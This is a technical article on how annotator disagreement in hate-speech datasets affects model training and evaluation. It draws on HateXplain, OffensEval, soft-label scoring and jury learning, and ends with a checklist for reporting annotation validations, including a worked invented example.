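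Dataset makers can estimate what their keywords missed by also labelling a random sample, but the sample has to be large. If at most 3% of tweets are hateful, 1,000 random tweets would include no more than about 30 hateful ones. If one in eight of those contains none of the keywords, the sample would include only about four that the keywords missed, which is too few to estimate what was missed for each of seven target groups.

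## How disputed items change model scores, and how to keep them

Excluding disputed items also changes the scores of models tested on the remaining items and can hide a difference between groups. In the earlier example, annotators disputed 100 of 1,000 hateful posts about group A and 80 of 200 about group B. Suppose a model detects 90% of the clear posts and 50% of the disputed ones for both groups.

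| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear posts found | 810 of 900 | 108 of 120 |
| Disputed posts found | 50 of 100 | 40 of 80 |
| Share of all hateful posts found | 86% | 74% |
| Share found after exclusion | 90% | 90% |

A developer who tested only on the clear posts would conclude that the model works equally well for both groups. In use, it would miss 14% of the hateful posts about A and 26% of those about B. The difference arises only because B has more disputed posts. The example assumes that all 180 disputed posts are hateful. In a real dataset, annotators couldn't agree on whether such posts are hateful, so scores on them are hard to interpret.

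### Agreed and disputed posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues measured the effect on HateXplain, where the three annotators assigned to each post disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They trained three classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model often adapted for this kind of task. The first learned the majority label. The second learned soft labels, which are the shares of votes, so a post with two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" had targets of two thirds and one third. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged these outputs to make its prediction.

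| Accuracy against the majority label | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed, majority "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Disputed, majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Soft labels made almost no difference. On the 405 test posts where annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", the second model got about four more right than the first. The third model had the widest gap between unanimous and disputed posts, at 28 points compared with 22 for the other two. It mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Subtracting the published figures gives it an accuracy of about 71% on disputed posts with a "normal" majority, compared with 57% for the first model.

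The third model was also less confident when it mislabeled posts that divided annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive". It gave the wrong label an average probability of 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the first model. This could help a platform that sends uncertain posts to a human moderator, but only if the model is more confident when it is right, which this comparison does not test because it covers only errors.

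Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair unreliable labels, and that the problem has to be fixed during annotation. Their experiment only partly supports this. They tested one small, old model on one dataset, and with three votes per post, a two-to-one split may come from a single misreading.

The paper reports a test set of 1,892 posts, but its class totals (782 normal, 548 offensive and 594 hate speech) add up to 1,924. The 1,892 figure is probably a mistake, because 1,924 fits the overall accuracies better and matches the number of test posts listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain*.

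The card's training, validation and test sets contain 19,229 posts in total, 919 fewer than annotators labelled. That matches the 919 posts with three different votes that *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) set aside, so the official sets already lack the most disputed posts. The figure of 48.7% therefore covers only two-to-one splits. Counting the 919 excluded posts as well, about 51% of the whole collection is disputed.

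### What a one-vote majority can tell

Part of the gap in model scores between unanimous and disputed posts would appear even if a model made no mistakes. Suppose that 80% of people would call each of 1,000 posts hateful, and that three people drawn at random vote on each post. On average, the votes would split as follows.

| Votes | Posts | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Three "hateful" | 512 | Hateful |
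| Two "hateful", one "non-hateful" | 384 | Hateful |
| One "hateful", two "non-hateful" | 96 | Non-hateful |
| Three "non-hateful" | 8 | Non-hateful |

If most people would call every post hateful, a model that always answers "hateful" makes no errors. It still matches the annotators' majority label on 98% of the unanimous posts (512 of 520) but only 80% of the disputed ones (384 of 480). This gap of 18 points is close to the 22 points in HateXplain.

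If a share *p* of people would choose a label and three annotators split two to one, the odds that the majority chose that label are *p*²(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *p*)², which simplifies to *p* to (1 − *p*). The odds are the same for a three-to-two vote or any other majority of one. When the public is evenly divided on a post, either label is equally likely to win, so no model can expect to match the majority label more than half the time.

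On each two-to-one post in HateXplain, two of the three annotators matched the majority label, so the annotators' accuracy on these disputed posts was 67%, compared with 58% for the first model. On unanimous posts it was 100%, compared with 80%, so the model trailed the annotators by less on the disputed posts. This comparison overstates the annotators' accuracy, because each one's vote helped to decide the label, but it shows that the model's 58% is less poor than it looks.

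Some labels may be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examined a model whose predictions differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of them problematic, for example because annotators had labelled derogatory language about a group as "normal". If the model had been right on all 335, its accuracy would rise from 69% to 86%. The true figure must be lower, since a doubtful label doesn't make the model's answer correct. The reviewers also didn't check the posts where the model's prediction matched the label, and some of those labels were presumably wrong too.

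### Training and testing by level of agreement

Researchers knew well before the HateXplain study that annotator agreement affects model scores. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) studied this effect with a dataset they built from 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Five American crowdworkers judged whether each tweet was offensive, a broader category than hate speech. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who scored below 70% on tweets with known answers, which makes carelessness a less likely cause of the remaining disagreement. The workers were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and split three to two on 28%.

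The researchers then trained BERT on sets of 900 tweets from each level of agreement, half of them offensive, and tested it on each level separately. The scores below are F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags.

| Trained on | Tested on unanimous tweets | Tested on four-to-one tweets | Tested on three-to-two tweets |
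|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and four-to-one (1,800 tweets) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| Unanimous (900 tweets) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| Three-to-two (900 tweets) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

Disputed tweets lowered the scores far more in testing than in training. On tweets that split the annotators three to two, every model scored little better than guessing, which gives about 0.5 on balanced data. Training on such tweets didn't improve scores on them and lowered scores on the unanimous ones by about 20 points. Adding 900 of them to the 1,800 clearer tweets lowered the overall score only from 0.755 to 0.745. Developers training a model to assign single labels therefore lose little by leaving disputed items out of the training data, but leaving them out of the test data inflates the score.

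The labels on disputed tweets carried information. A model trained only on tweets whose annotators split three to two scored 0.639 over the three topics, and 0.505 when the researchers replaced the labels with random ones. Some earlier work had suggested settling disputed items by coin toss, which would discard this information.

Leonardelli and colleagues also looked at OffensEval 2020, a public competition in which most systems had scored above 0.90 on English tweets. They had crowdworkers relabel 1,173 tweets from the test set, and at least four of the five workers agreed on more than 90% of them. The average score of 81 submitted systems was 0.915 on the unanimous tweets, 0.817 on the four-to-one tweets and 0.656 on the three-to-two tweets. The competition's scores were therefore high in good part because it contained few disputed tweets.

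When a new group judged the tweets, its majority label differed from the official one on 75 of them. About half of these were among the 113 tweets with a three-to-two vote, so roughly a third of those disputed tweets changed label, compared with about one in 28 of the others. This is direct evidence that labels decided by one vote are an unstable standard for scoring models.

Disputed tweets are less common in ordinary data than in a dataset designed to contain many of them, but they are more common among offensive tweets than among others. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the 400,000 tweets from which they drew their sample would get a three-to-two vote. By their figures, this includes 39% of the offensive tweets but only 9% of the others. Dropping such tweets from a test set would remove nearly two in five of the tweets a detector is meant to find.

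*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) later found the same decline with several models on Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 large language models on texts from a range of annotation studies. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models agreed with a held-out human annotator on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided people. Better models therefore don't remove the drop, as one would expect if much of it comes from the texts or the instructions.

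### Correcting a score for disagreement

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compares each prediction with the opinions of all the annotators instead of splitting the test set by agreement. Raw votes include slips, so the researchers first estimate the answer each annotator would give most often if asked repeatedly. Their main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google, in which annotators labelled some comments twice.

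1. Measure how often annotators contradict themselves. On comments that between 55% and 60% of annotators called toxic, a repeated label differed from the first 29.1% of the time. If *f* is the chance that a single answer departs from the annotator's usual one, two answers differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), so *f* is about 0.18.
2. Remove this noise from the votes. For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, the corrected share is (0.6 − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*), or about 0.65.
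3. Draw at least ten labels for each comment from the corrected shares, and score the model's one prediction against each of them.

The researchers applied this correction to an ideal classifier that always gives the majority label. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it rates a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, fell from a perfect 1.0 on the usual test to 0.734. It caught only 49.4% of the "toxic" opinions, because about half of them came from people the majority had outvoted on that comment. A real model's ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

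The size of the correction is uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues estimated *f* by another method that doesn't need repeated labels, the ideal classifier scored 0.806 instead of 0.734. They also tested the correction on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, where it closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap between the ordinary score and the score against annotators' most frequent answers.

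The researchers also describe the ideal classifier's results as the highest any classifier could reach, which is true of accuracy but not of the measures they report for toxicity. A model could find every toxic opinion by flagging every comment, and the real model already found slightly more of them (49.9%) than the ideal one. A model that rated comments by their share of "toxic" votes could also beat the ideal classifier's ROC AUC, because it would also rank comments that have the same label.

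In *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) use Krippendorff's alpha to measure both how well annotators agree with each other and how well models agree with annotators. Their annotators labelled more than 180,000 YouTube comments and tweets in English, Italian and Slovenian as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Alpha was about 0.60 between annotators in each language, and between 0.57 and 0.60 between models and annotators on new posts. The researchers conclude that annotator agreement limits what a model can achieve.

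A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If 80% of people would call a post hateful, two random annotators agree on it 68% of the time, but a model that labels every post hateful agrees with a random annotator 80% of the time. Agreement between annotators is therefore more useful for finding where a model falls short of people than as a limit on its score. For violent posts, F1 between annotators was 0.55 to 0.62, while the models reached 0.26 to 0.39 on new posts. Accuracy at separating violent posts from all others was 99%, which would have hidden this gap.

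### Soft labels and how to score them

The simplest way to keep disputed items is to publish every vote, with an anonymous code for each annotator. Users can then apply their own agreement rule or train on the votes directly. They need the codes to model individual annotators or find careless ones. Leonardelli and colleagues left the codes out so that nobody could infer an annotator's preferences from the data. This is a reasonable concern when the posts are political, and dataset makers should weigh it before they recruit annotators, who can be asked for consent.

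If individual votes are available, developers can train on soft labels or treat each vote as a separate training example, as Kralj Novak and colleagues did. The two methods are nearly equivalent. For a post with two "hateful" votes and one "non-hateful" vote, the average training loss over the three examples equals the loss for a soft label of two thirds "hateful" and one third "non-hateful".

The score of a model that gives a probability for each label should reflect how close those probabilities are to the annotators' votes. If three of five annotators call a post hateful, its soft label is 0.6 hateful and 0.4 not hateful. A common measure is cross-entropy, −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of votes for label *k* and *q*ₖ is the model's probability for it. Another is Manhattan distance, Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|. Lower is better for both.

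| Model's probability of "hateful" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance | Label with a cut-off at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 | Hateful |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.60 | Non-hateful |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 | Hateful |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.78 | Hateful |

The model that predicts the exact split still has a cross-entropy of 0.67, whereas a perfect prediction on a unanimous post scores 0. Average cross-entropy therefore rises with the share of disputed posts, so comparing it between datasets is misleading. Manhattan distance avoids this problem. Cross-entropy also becomes very large when a model is nearly certain of a label that some annotators rejected. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, a competition on learning from disagreement that used cross-entropy as its main measure, one team scored 11.6 on a dataset where the sixth-placed team scored 0.475.

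Neither measure shows whether the model makes good decisions. In the table, a probability of 0.3 scores at least as well as 0.9 on both, but it leads to the label that most annotators rejected. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that soft measures in general test whether a model's probabilities match people's votes, not whether its decisions are good. Systems can also rank differently on majority labels and on vote shares. In EXIST 2023, a competition on sexist tweets with six votes each, the team that came first on majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th on vote shares, according to *What Majority Labels Hide*.

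This helps explain why soft labels seemed useless in HateXplain. A model that has learned that annotators split two to one still gives the majority label when it has to pick one, so accuracy against that label doesn't measure whether it learned the split. *What Majority Labels Hide* measured how closely models matched annotators' votes on Arabic comments on sexism. Soft labels brought models closer to the votes on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and overall F1 hardly changed.

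Soft labels can also improve accuracy. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a study of image recognition, they raised accuracy on a set of ambiguous images by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points, beyond the gain from correcting the labels. This gain may not carry over to hate speech, where people disagree about values as well as about what they see.

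With three votes per post, a soft label often shows no disagreement even when one person in five would dissent. Projects that plan to use soft labels therefore need more votes per post, at least for the test set.

### Predicting individual annotators and choosing a jury

A soft label records the share of annotators who dissented but not who they were. If the same two annotators in ten always recognise insults in a dialect, a model trained on soft labels learns only that 20% of annotators object. A model that predicts each annotator's answer can also learn which annotators object to what.

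*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) uses such predictions to let developers decide whose views count. The developer chooses what kinds of people are on a panel and in what proportions, and the model predicts how that panel would vote. Suppose 70% of group B would call an insinuation about B hateful, and 30% of other people would. The expected share of "hateful" votes is 34% if one panel member in ten belongs to B and 54% if six in ten do, which changes the label. In an ordinary majority vote, the panel is whoever signed up to annotate, so its composition is not deliberately chosen.

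Choosing a panel requires knowing annotators' backgrounds, which HateXplain doesn't record, and accurately predicting how particular people will label an item. The third model in the HateXplain study had an output for each annotator but averaged them with equal weight, which largely recreates a majority vote. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against choosing a panel.

Large language models don't solve the prediction problem either. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) asked them to produce the votes for tweets on the topics that Leonardelli and colleagues had covered. The models predicted majority labels well but struggled to reproduce the annotators' disagreement, with many errors on irony and other implicit offence.

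### The 2025 shared task

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that is the best recent comparison of these methods. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of votes on each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. Because of the problems with cross-entropy, the organisers replaced it with Manhattan distance or, for ratings on a scale, with Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale a prediction is off.

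None of the four datasets covered hate speech, although the 2023 edition had included it. The table shows the best system's average error in predicting individual annotators' labels, compared with a baseline that always predicts the most common label. For ratings, the error is the distance between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale's length.

| Dataset | Annotators | Best system | Baseline |
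|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in replies on Twitter and Reddit | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated from −5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |

The irony dataset is the closest to a typical hate speech collection, with hundreds of crowdworkers and a yes-or-no question about short posts. The best system beat the baseline by less than three points, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Predicting the distribution of votes went somewhat better. The winning team's estimate of the share of "ironic" votes was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

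The large gains came from datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained their choices in writing. The three leading systems all used these explanations, which may reveal the label they justify. Few hate speech projects collect similar data.

The two teams that came first overall gave large language models examples of each annotator's earlier labels. The winner found that these examples produced most of its gains and that personal details such as age and gender added almost nothing, though another team did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. This fits the modest effects of identity in annotation studies. The results suggest that dataset makers gain more from having each annotator label many items than from asking more questions about their background.

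All the annotators in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether a system can predict the views of people it has no labels from. A platform would need to do this for its users.

### Hatefulness as a matter of degree

In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and colleagues used to study target groups, annotators answer ten graded questions about each comment instead of a single yes-or-no question. They rate, for example, whether it is insulting, dehumanising or a call for violence. A statistical model from the Rasch family, which testing organisations use to score exams, combines the answers into one hatefulness score.

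In the simplest version of this model, with yes-or-no questions, the log-odds of a "yes" are *h* + *s* − *d*, where *h* is the comment's hatefulness, *s* is the annotator's strictness and *d* is how extreme the question is. If *h* and *d* are both 0, a strict annotator with *s* = 1 says "yes" 73% of the time and a lenient one with *s* = −1 says "yes" 27% of the time. A "yes" from the lenient annotator therefore raises the estimate of *h* by more. Because the model accounts for the difference in strictness, a split vote between the two doesn't have to be settled by a majority.

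The model gives each annotator one value for strictness, whatever the comment is about, so it doesn't fit someone who is strict about antisemitism and lenient about abuse of immigrants. Studies of racist beliefs among annotators suggest that such people are common. Combining everything into one score also assumes that insults, dehumanisation and threats can be measured on a single scale.

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend a simpler 1-to-5 scale instead of a choice between "offensive" and "hate speech". They predict that annotators would disagree less and that the gap in accuracy between unanimous and disputed posts would shrink below 22 points, but they didn't test this. A scale would probably reduce disagreement between neighbouring ratings, since the difference between a 3 and a 4 is small. A platform that bans hate speech but allows offensive posts would still have to decide which ratings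 to ban.

### When a single label is the right choice

Gordon and colleagues object to soft scoring because a platform must either leave a post up or take it down. A model that exactly reproduces the split of opinion gets a perfect soft score, but whichever decision the platform makes will displease a large minority.

A platform can make a single decision about each post after the model has predicted the votes. A majority label fixes the cut-off at half of the votes before anyone has considered the consequences of mistakes. A platform could instead remove a post when the model predicts that 70% of people would call it hateful, or send it to a moderator at 40%. Sending posts to moderators requires recognising disputed posts, and models are still poor at this. Leonardelli and colleagues failed to train BERT to separate ambiguous tweets from clear ones, and *What Majority Labels Hide* reports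 that neither soft labels nor per-annotator training reliably identified disputed comments.

When a project labels posts under a fixed policy, most annotators can also get a post wrong. Under HateCheck's definition, for example, abuse of artists isn't hate speech. If two of three annotators forget this and vote "hateful", a soft label of two thirds trains the model on their mistake. Such a project should keep the spread of votes only for posts on which the policy has no clear answer.

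Single labels are easiest to justify in diagnostic tests. Developers learn that something basic is wrong when a model misses "I hate [IDENTITY]", but they learn almost nothing when it gives the minority answer on an item that split annotators three to two. A test suite should therefore use only clear cases for its main score, and its makers can put the disputed items in a separate file with all their votes. Developers can then compare the model's probabilities with those votes, group by group, without affecting the results on the clear cases.

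## Reporting a validation and checking someone else's

Dataset users rarely see the annotation process, so they have to judge the labels from what the makers published, and kappa alone is not enough to do that.

### What to report

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The full instructions, and whether annotators applied a rule or gave their own view | Low agreement suggests a faulty rule in the first case and differing opinions in the second |
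| Who the annotators were, how the makers chose and trained them, and whether they wrote any items | Annotators with the same gap in their knowledge can agree on a wrong label, and writers already know the label they intended |
| The number of items, the votes per item and the method of assigning items | Fleiss' kappa assumes random assignment, and the number of votes affects how many items pass |
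| How many items received each split of votes | Readers can recalculate the agreement and see what another rule would have removed |
| The coefficient's full name, its value on all items before exclusion, a confidence interval and the share of "hateful" votes | Several coefficients share the name "kappa", and all of them rise if disputed items are left out |
| The agreement rule, and when the makers chose it | Makers who have seen the votes can pick a rule that suits them |
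| Any discussion, correction or replacement of items | Votes cast after a discussion are not independent |
| Exclusions by target group, label and kind of speech, with failed items counted separately | The losses may fall mostly on one group |
| Every vote, including those on removed items | Readers can apply their own rule or look for a careless annotator |

Röttger and colleagues published HateCheck's annotator votes in a format that other dataset makers could follow. For each of the 3,901 cases, the files give the text, gold label, target group, annotators' labels, and codes for the case and its template. Readers can use these to calculate kappa for one group or resample whole templates.

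Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a standard way to describe the people and texts behind a dataset. They were concerned that developers use data from some populations to build technology for others. Röttger and colleagues wrote a data statement for HateCheck with six headings: the reasons for creating the texts, the language variety, the speakers, the annotators, the circumstances of writing, and the characteristics of the texts. Under "speakers", they report that the lead author, a non-native speaker of English, wrote most of the cases, and that two co-authors, one of them a native speaker, reviewed them. This helps readers judge whether the sentences sound natural.

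None of the six headings in a data statement covers the results of a validation. HateCheck's statement describes how ten annotators labelled the 3,901 cases, but the kappa, the agreement rule and the 173 exclusions appear only in the paper's main text. Dataset makers who publish a data statement still need to report the validation separately, preferably on the same page, because many users will read only the page they download the data from.

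### How often the information is missing

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 69 of the 135 datasets (51%) lack a clear account of quality checks, and 78 (58%) lack annotator demographics. Some dataset makers may have worked carefully without reporting it, but users can't tell them apart from makers who checked nothing.

Even when dataset makers describe their annotators, they tend to report what is easy to ask. Age and gender are each available for 33 datasets, but political leanings for only three. Annotators' beliefs can matter more than their backgrounds, so an average score on a short questionnaire about those beliefs would help readers judge a likely skew better than a table of ages would. Makers can report that average without publishing a profile of each person.

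Wang and colleagues also want researchers to document the value judgements behind their datasets, since even a strict rule reflects the views of whoever wrote it. This is sound advice, but a general admission that the makers' values influenced the labels is of little use to a reader. It is more helpful to state a decision that others might have made differently, such as counting hostility towards men as hate speech, and to say how many items it affects.

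Wang and colleagues describe two ways to protect the people whose posts are collected for a dataset. Its makers can publish only the posts' identification numbers, so that a post disappears from the dataset once its author or the platform deletes it, or they can publish the text without identifying details. Publishing only the numbers respects deletion, but nobody can repeat the validation exactly once posts are gone. *SGHateCheck* could use only 16,038 of the 16,914 tweets in a 2016 dataset to train models, because some were no longer accessible. The missing tweets are unlikely to be a random sample, since platforms delete hateful posts more often than others. Makers who publish only the numbers should therefore also publish the vote counts for each target group and label, which don't depend on the posts staying online.

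### Three reports that disagree with themselves

A reader can often test a report using its own numbers, by checking whether the totals add up and whether the agreement score fits the votes. These checks are possible for the three test suites below because they are better documented than most datasets. The discrepancies the checks turn up look like mistakes in writing up the work and don't show that the labels are wrong.

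In the description of HateCheck's data files, Röttger and colleagues attribute all 173 exclusions to low agreement, but in the paper they count only 22 failures. The sizes of the finished tests support the paper's count. Tests built from templates that name a group have 126, 133, 140 or 189 cases. These are all multiples of seven, as expected if the makers removed whole templates with seven versions each. Removing 173 failures one by one would almost certainly have left less regular numbers. Anyone who relied on the description would think 4.4% of the cases had failed instead of 0.6%.

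*SGHateCheck* reports an alpha of 0.672 for Tamil and describes it as calculated on the cases left after exclusion. The figure can't come from those 2,476 cases, because the two votes on each one matched, which would give an alpha of 1.

They may have calculated alpha on all 2,851 annotated Tamil cases instead, but that doesn't produce 0.672 either.

1. The two annotators disagreed on 292 cases, so observed disagreement is 10.2%.
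2. One of the models tested on the suite called every Tamil case non-hateful and was right 31.8% of the time, so about 68% of the retained cases are hateful. Adding the votes on the excluded cases leaves about two thirds of all votes "hateful".
3. Expected disagreement is then about 2 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.44.
4. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.102/0.44 = 0.77.

With this much disagreement, the published value for Tamil, 0.672, would require about 81% of the votes to be for the same label. The true value is probably higher, which matters because 0.672 is barely above Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Recalculating the value from the individual votes would settle the question.

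The same paper reports 16 annotators in one place and 18 in another, and both 10,926 and 11,373 annotated cases. The totals for the four languages add up to 10,926, so that figure is probably right.

*SEAHateCheck* gives the average share of high-quality cases as 0.83 in the text and 0.89 in a table. The counts match the first figure, since 13,579 of 16,415 cases is 83%. The table also gives rates for the four languages of *SGHateCheck*, which equal that suite's shares of unanimous cases: 0.91 for Malay and Singlish, 0.90 for Tamil and 0.82 for Mandarin. These shares include cases where all annotators agreed on a label that contradicted the template. The 0.89 is therefore probably the share of cases with unanimous votes, and the 0.83 the share that also had the intended label and no flags.

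The reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 supports this reading. If three annotators are unanimous on 89% of cases and split two to one on the rest, 92.7% of annotator pairs agree. About 68% of the cases came from hateful templates and annotators called about 5% nonsensical, so the agreement expected by chance is roughly 0.51, which gives a kappa of 0.85. If annotators were unanimous on only 83% of cases, kappa would be about 0.77.

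The two meanings of "high quality" lead to opposite comparisons with *SGHateCheck*. In one passage, the makers say their stricter rule gave a slightly lower rate than *SGHateCheck*'s, but in the table their rate is slightly higher, 0.89 against 0.88. If both table figures are shares of unanimous cases, annotators agreed about equally often on the two suites.

### Agreement measured after repair or discussion

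Rewriting unclear items and collecting new votes on them improves a dataset, but a kappa calculated afterwards describes only the revised items. The kappa from before the rewrite is also useful because it indicates how clear the instructions and the original wording were, while the later one indicates how reliable the published labels are.

*Hatemoji* reports only the second value, a Randolph's kappa of 0.85 for the final version of its test suite, after the researchers had replaced 119 of 3,930 cases. The replacements can have raised kappa by at most 0.04, because a case with three votes and two possible labels has at most two disagreeing pairs out of three. If annotators also corrected their votes on the other 170 cases that the researchers reviewed, that could have raised it by up to another 0.06.

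But this value doesn't fit the account of the review. A Randolph's kappa of 0.85 with two labels means that 92.5% of pairs agreed, so about 440 cases must have had a split vote. According to the main text, the researchers reviewed every case with any disagreement or flag in the first round, and there were only 289. The appendix may explain the difference, since it describes the replaced cases as those with "multiple disagreements or flags". If the review covered only these, many cases with a single dissenting vote were never reviewed. This would be a reasonable way to save time, but less thorough than the procedure in the main text.

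Das and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 for the Hindi test suite HateCheckHIn but don't say whether they calculated it before or after their two doctoral students settled every disagreement by discussion. They must have calculated it before, because afterwards the students agreed on every label and kappa would have been 1.

The kappa of 0.95 also gives a rough count of the disagreements. Of the 5,884 cases, 76% are hateful, so two annotators labelling at random in these proportions would disagree on 36.5% of them. At a kappa of 0.95, the students disagreed on a twentieth as many, or about 110 cases. Das and colleagues also removed 43 unrealistic cases, and it is unclear whether the kappa includes them. Even if the students had disagreed on all 43, including them would have lowered kappa by about 0.02.

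The two students' independence from the writers is harder to establish. Das and colleagues mention that the annotators received guidelines "while crafting the test cases", which may mean the students wrote some of the cases they later labelled. People who remember what they meant by a sentence will usually give it the intended label, and no calculation from the published figures can correct for that.

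### An example of a full report

The paragraph below reports an invented validation of a test suite, with numbers that allow the checks used above. The vote counts give an observed agreement of 0.949, and the share of "hateful" votes gives an expected agreement of 0.694² + 0.306² = 0.575, so kappa is 0.374/0.425 = 0.88. There are 15 + 8 + 4 + 3 = 30 items with fewer than four votes for the gold label, which matches the failures by label and by group.

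> The authors wrote 200 templates and filled each with the names of five target groups, which gave 700 hateful and 300 non-hateful items. Ten annotators, none of whom had written any items, applied the definition and rules printed in the appendix after labelling 60 practice items. They are aged 21 to 58, seven are native speakers of English, and four belong to at least one of the target groups. Each labelled 500 randomly assigned items, so every item received five votes. All five votes matched the gold label for 880 items, four for 90, three for 15, two for 8, one for 4 and none for 3. Fleiss' kappa on all 1,000 items was 0.88 (95% interval from resampling templates: 0.85 to 0.90), and 69.4% of the votes were "hateful". Kappa was lowest for items about disabled people (0.82) and highest for items about women (0.91). The authors decided before annotation that an item needed at least four votes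 for the gold label to pass. Eighteen hateful and 12 non-hateful items failed. Of the 200 items about each group, 11 failed for disabled people, six for gay people, five for Muslims, four for women and four for immigrants. The failures include eight of the 100 items that quote hate speech to condemn it. The annotators did not discuss their votes, and the authors did not change any item after annotation. The main file contains the 970 items that passed, and a separate file contains the 30 that failed. Comparisons between groups should use only the 176 templates that passed in all five versions. The authors have published every vote on all 1,000 items, with codes for the item, template and annotator.
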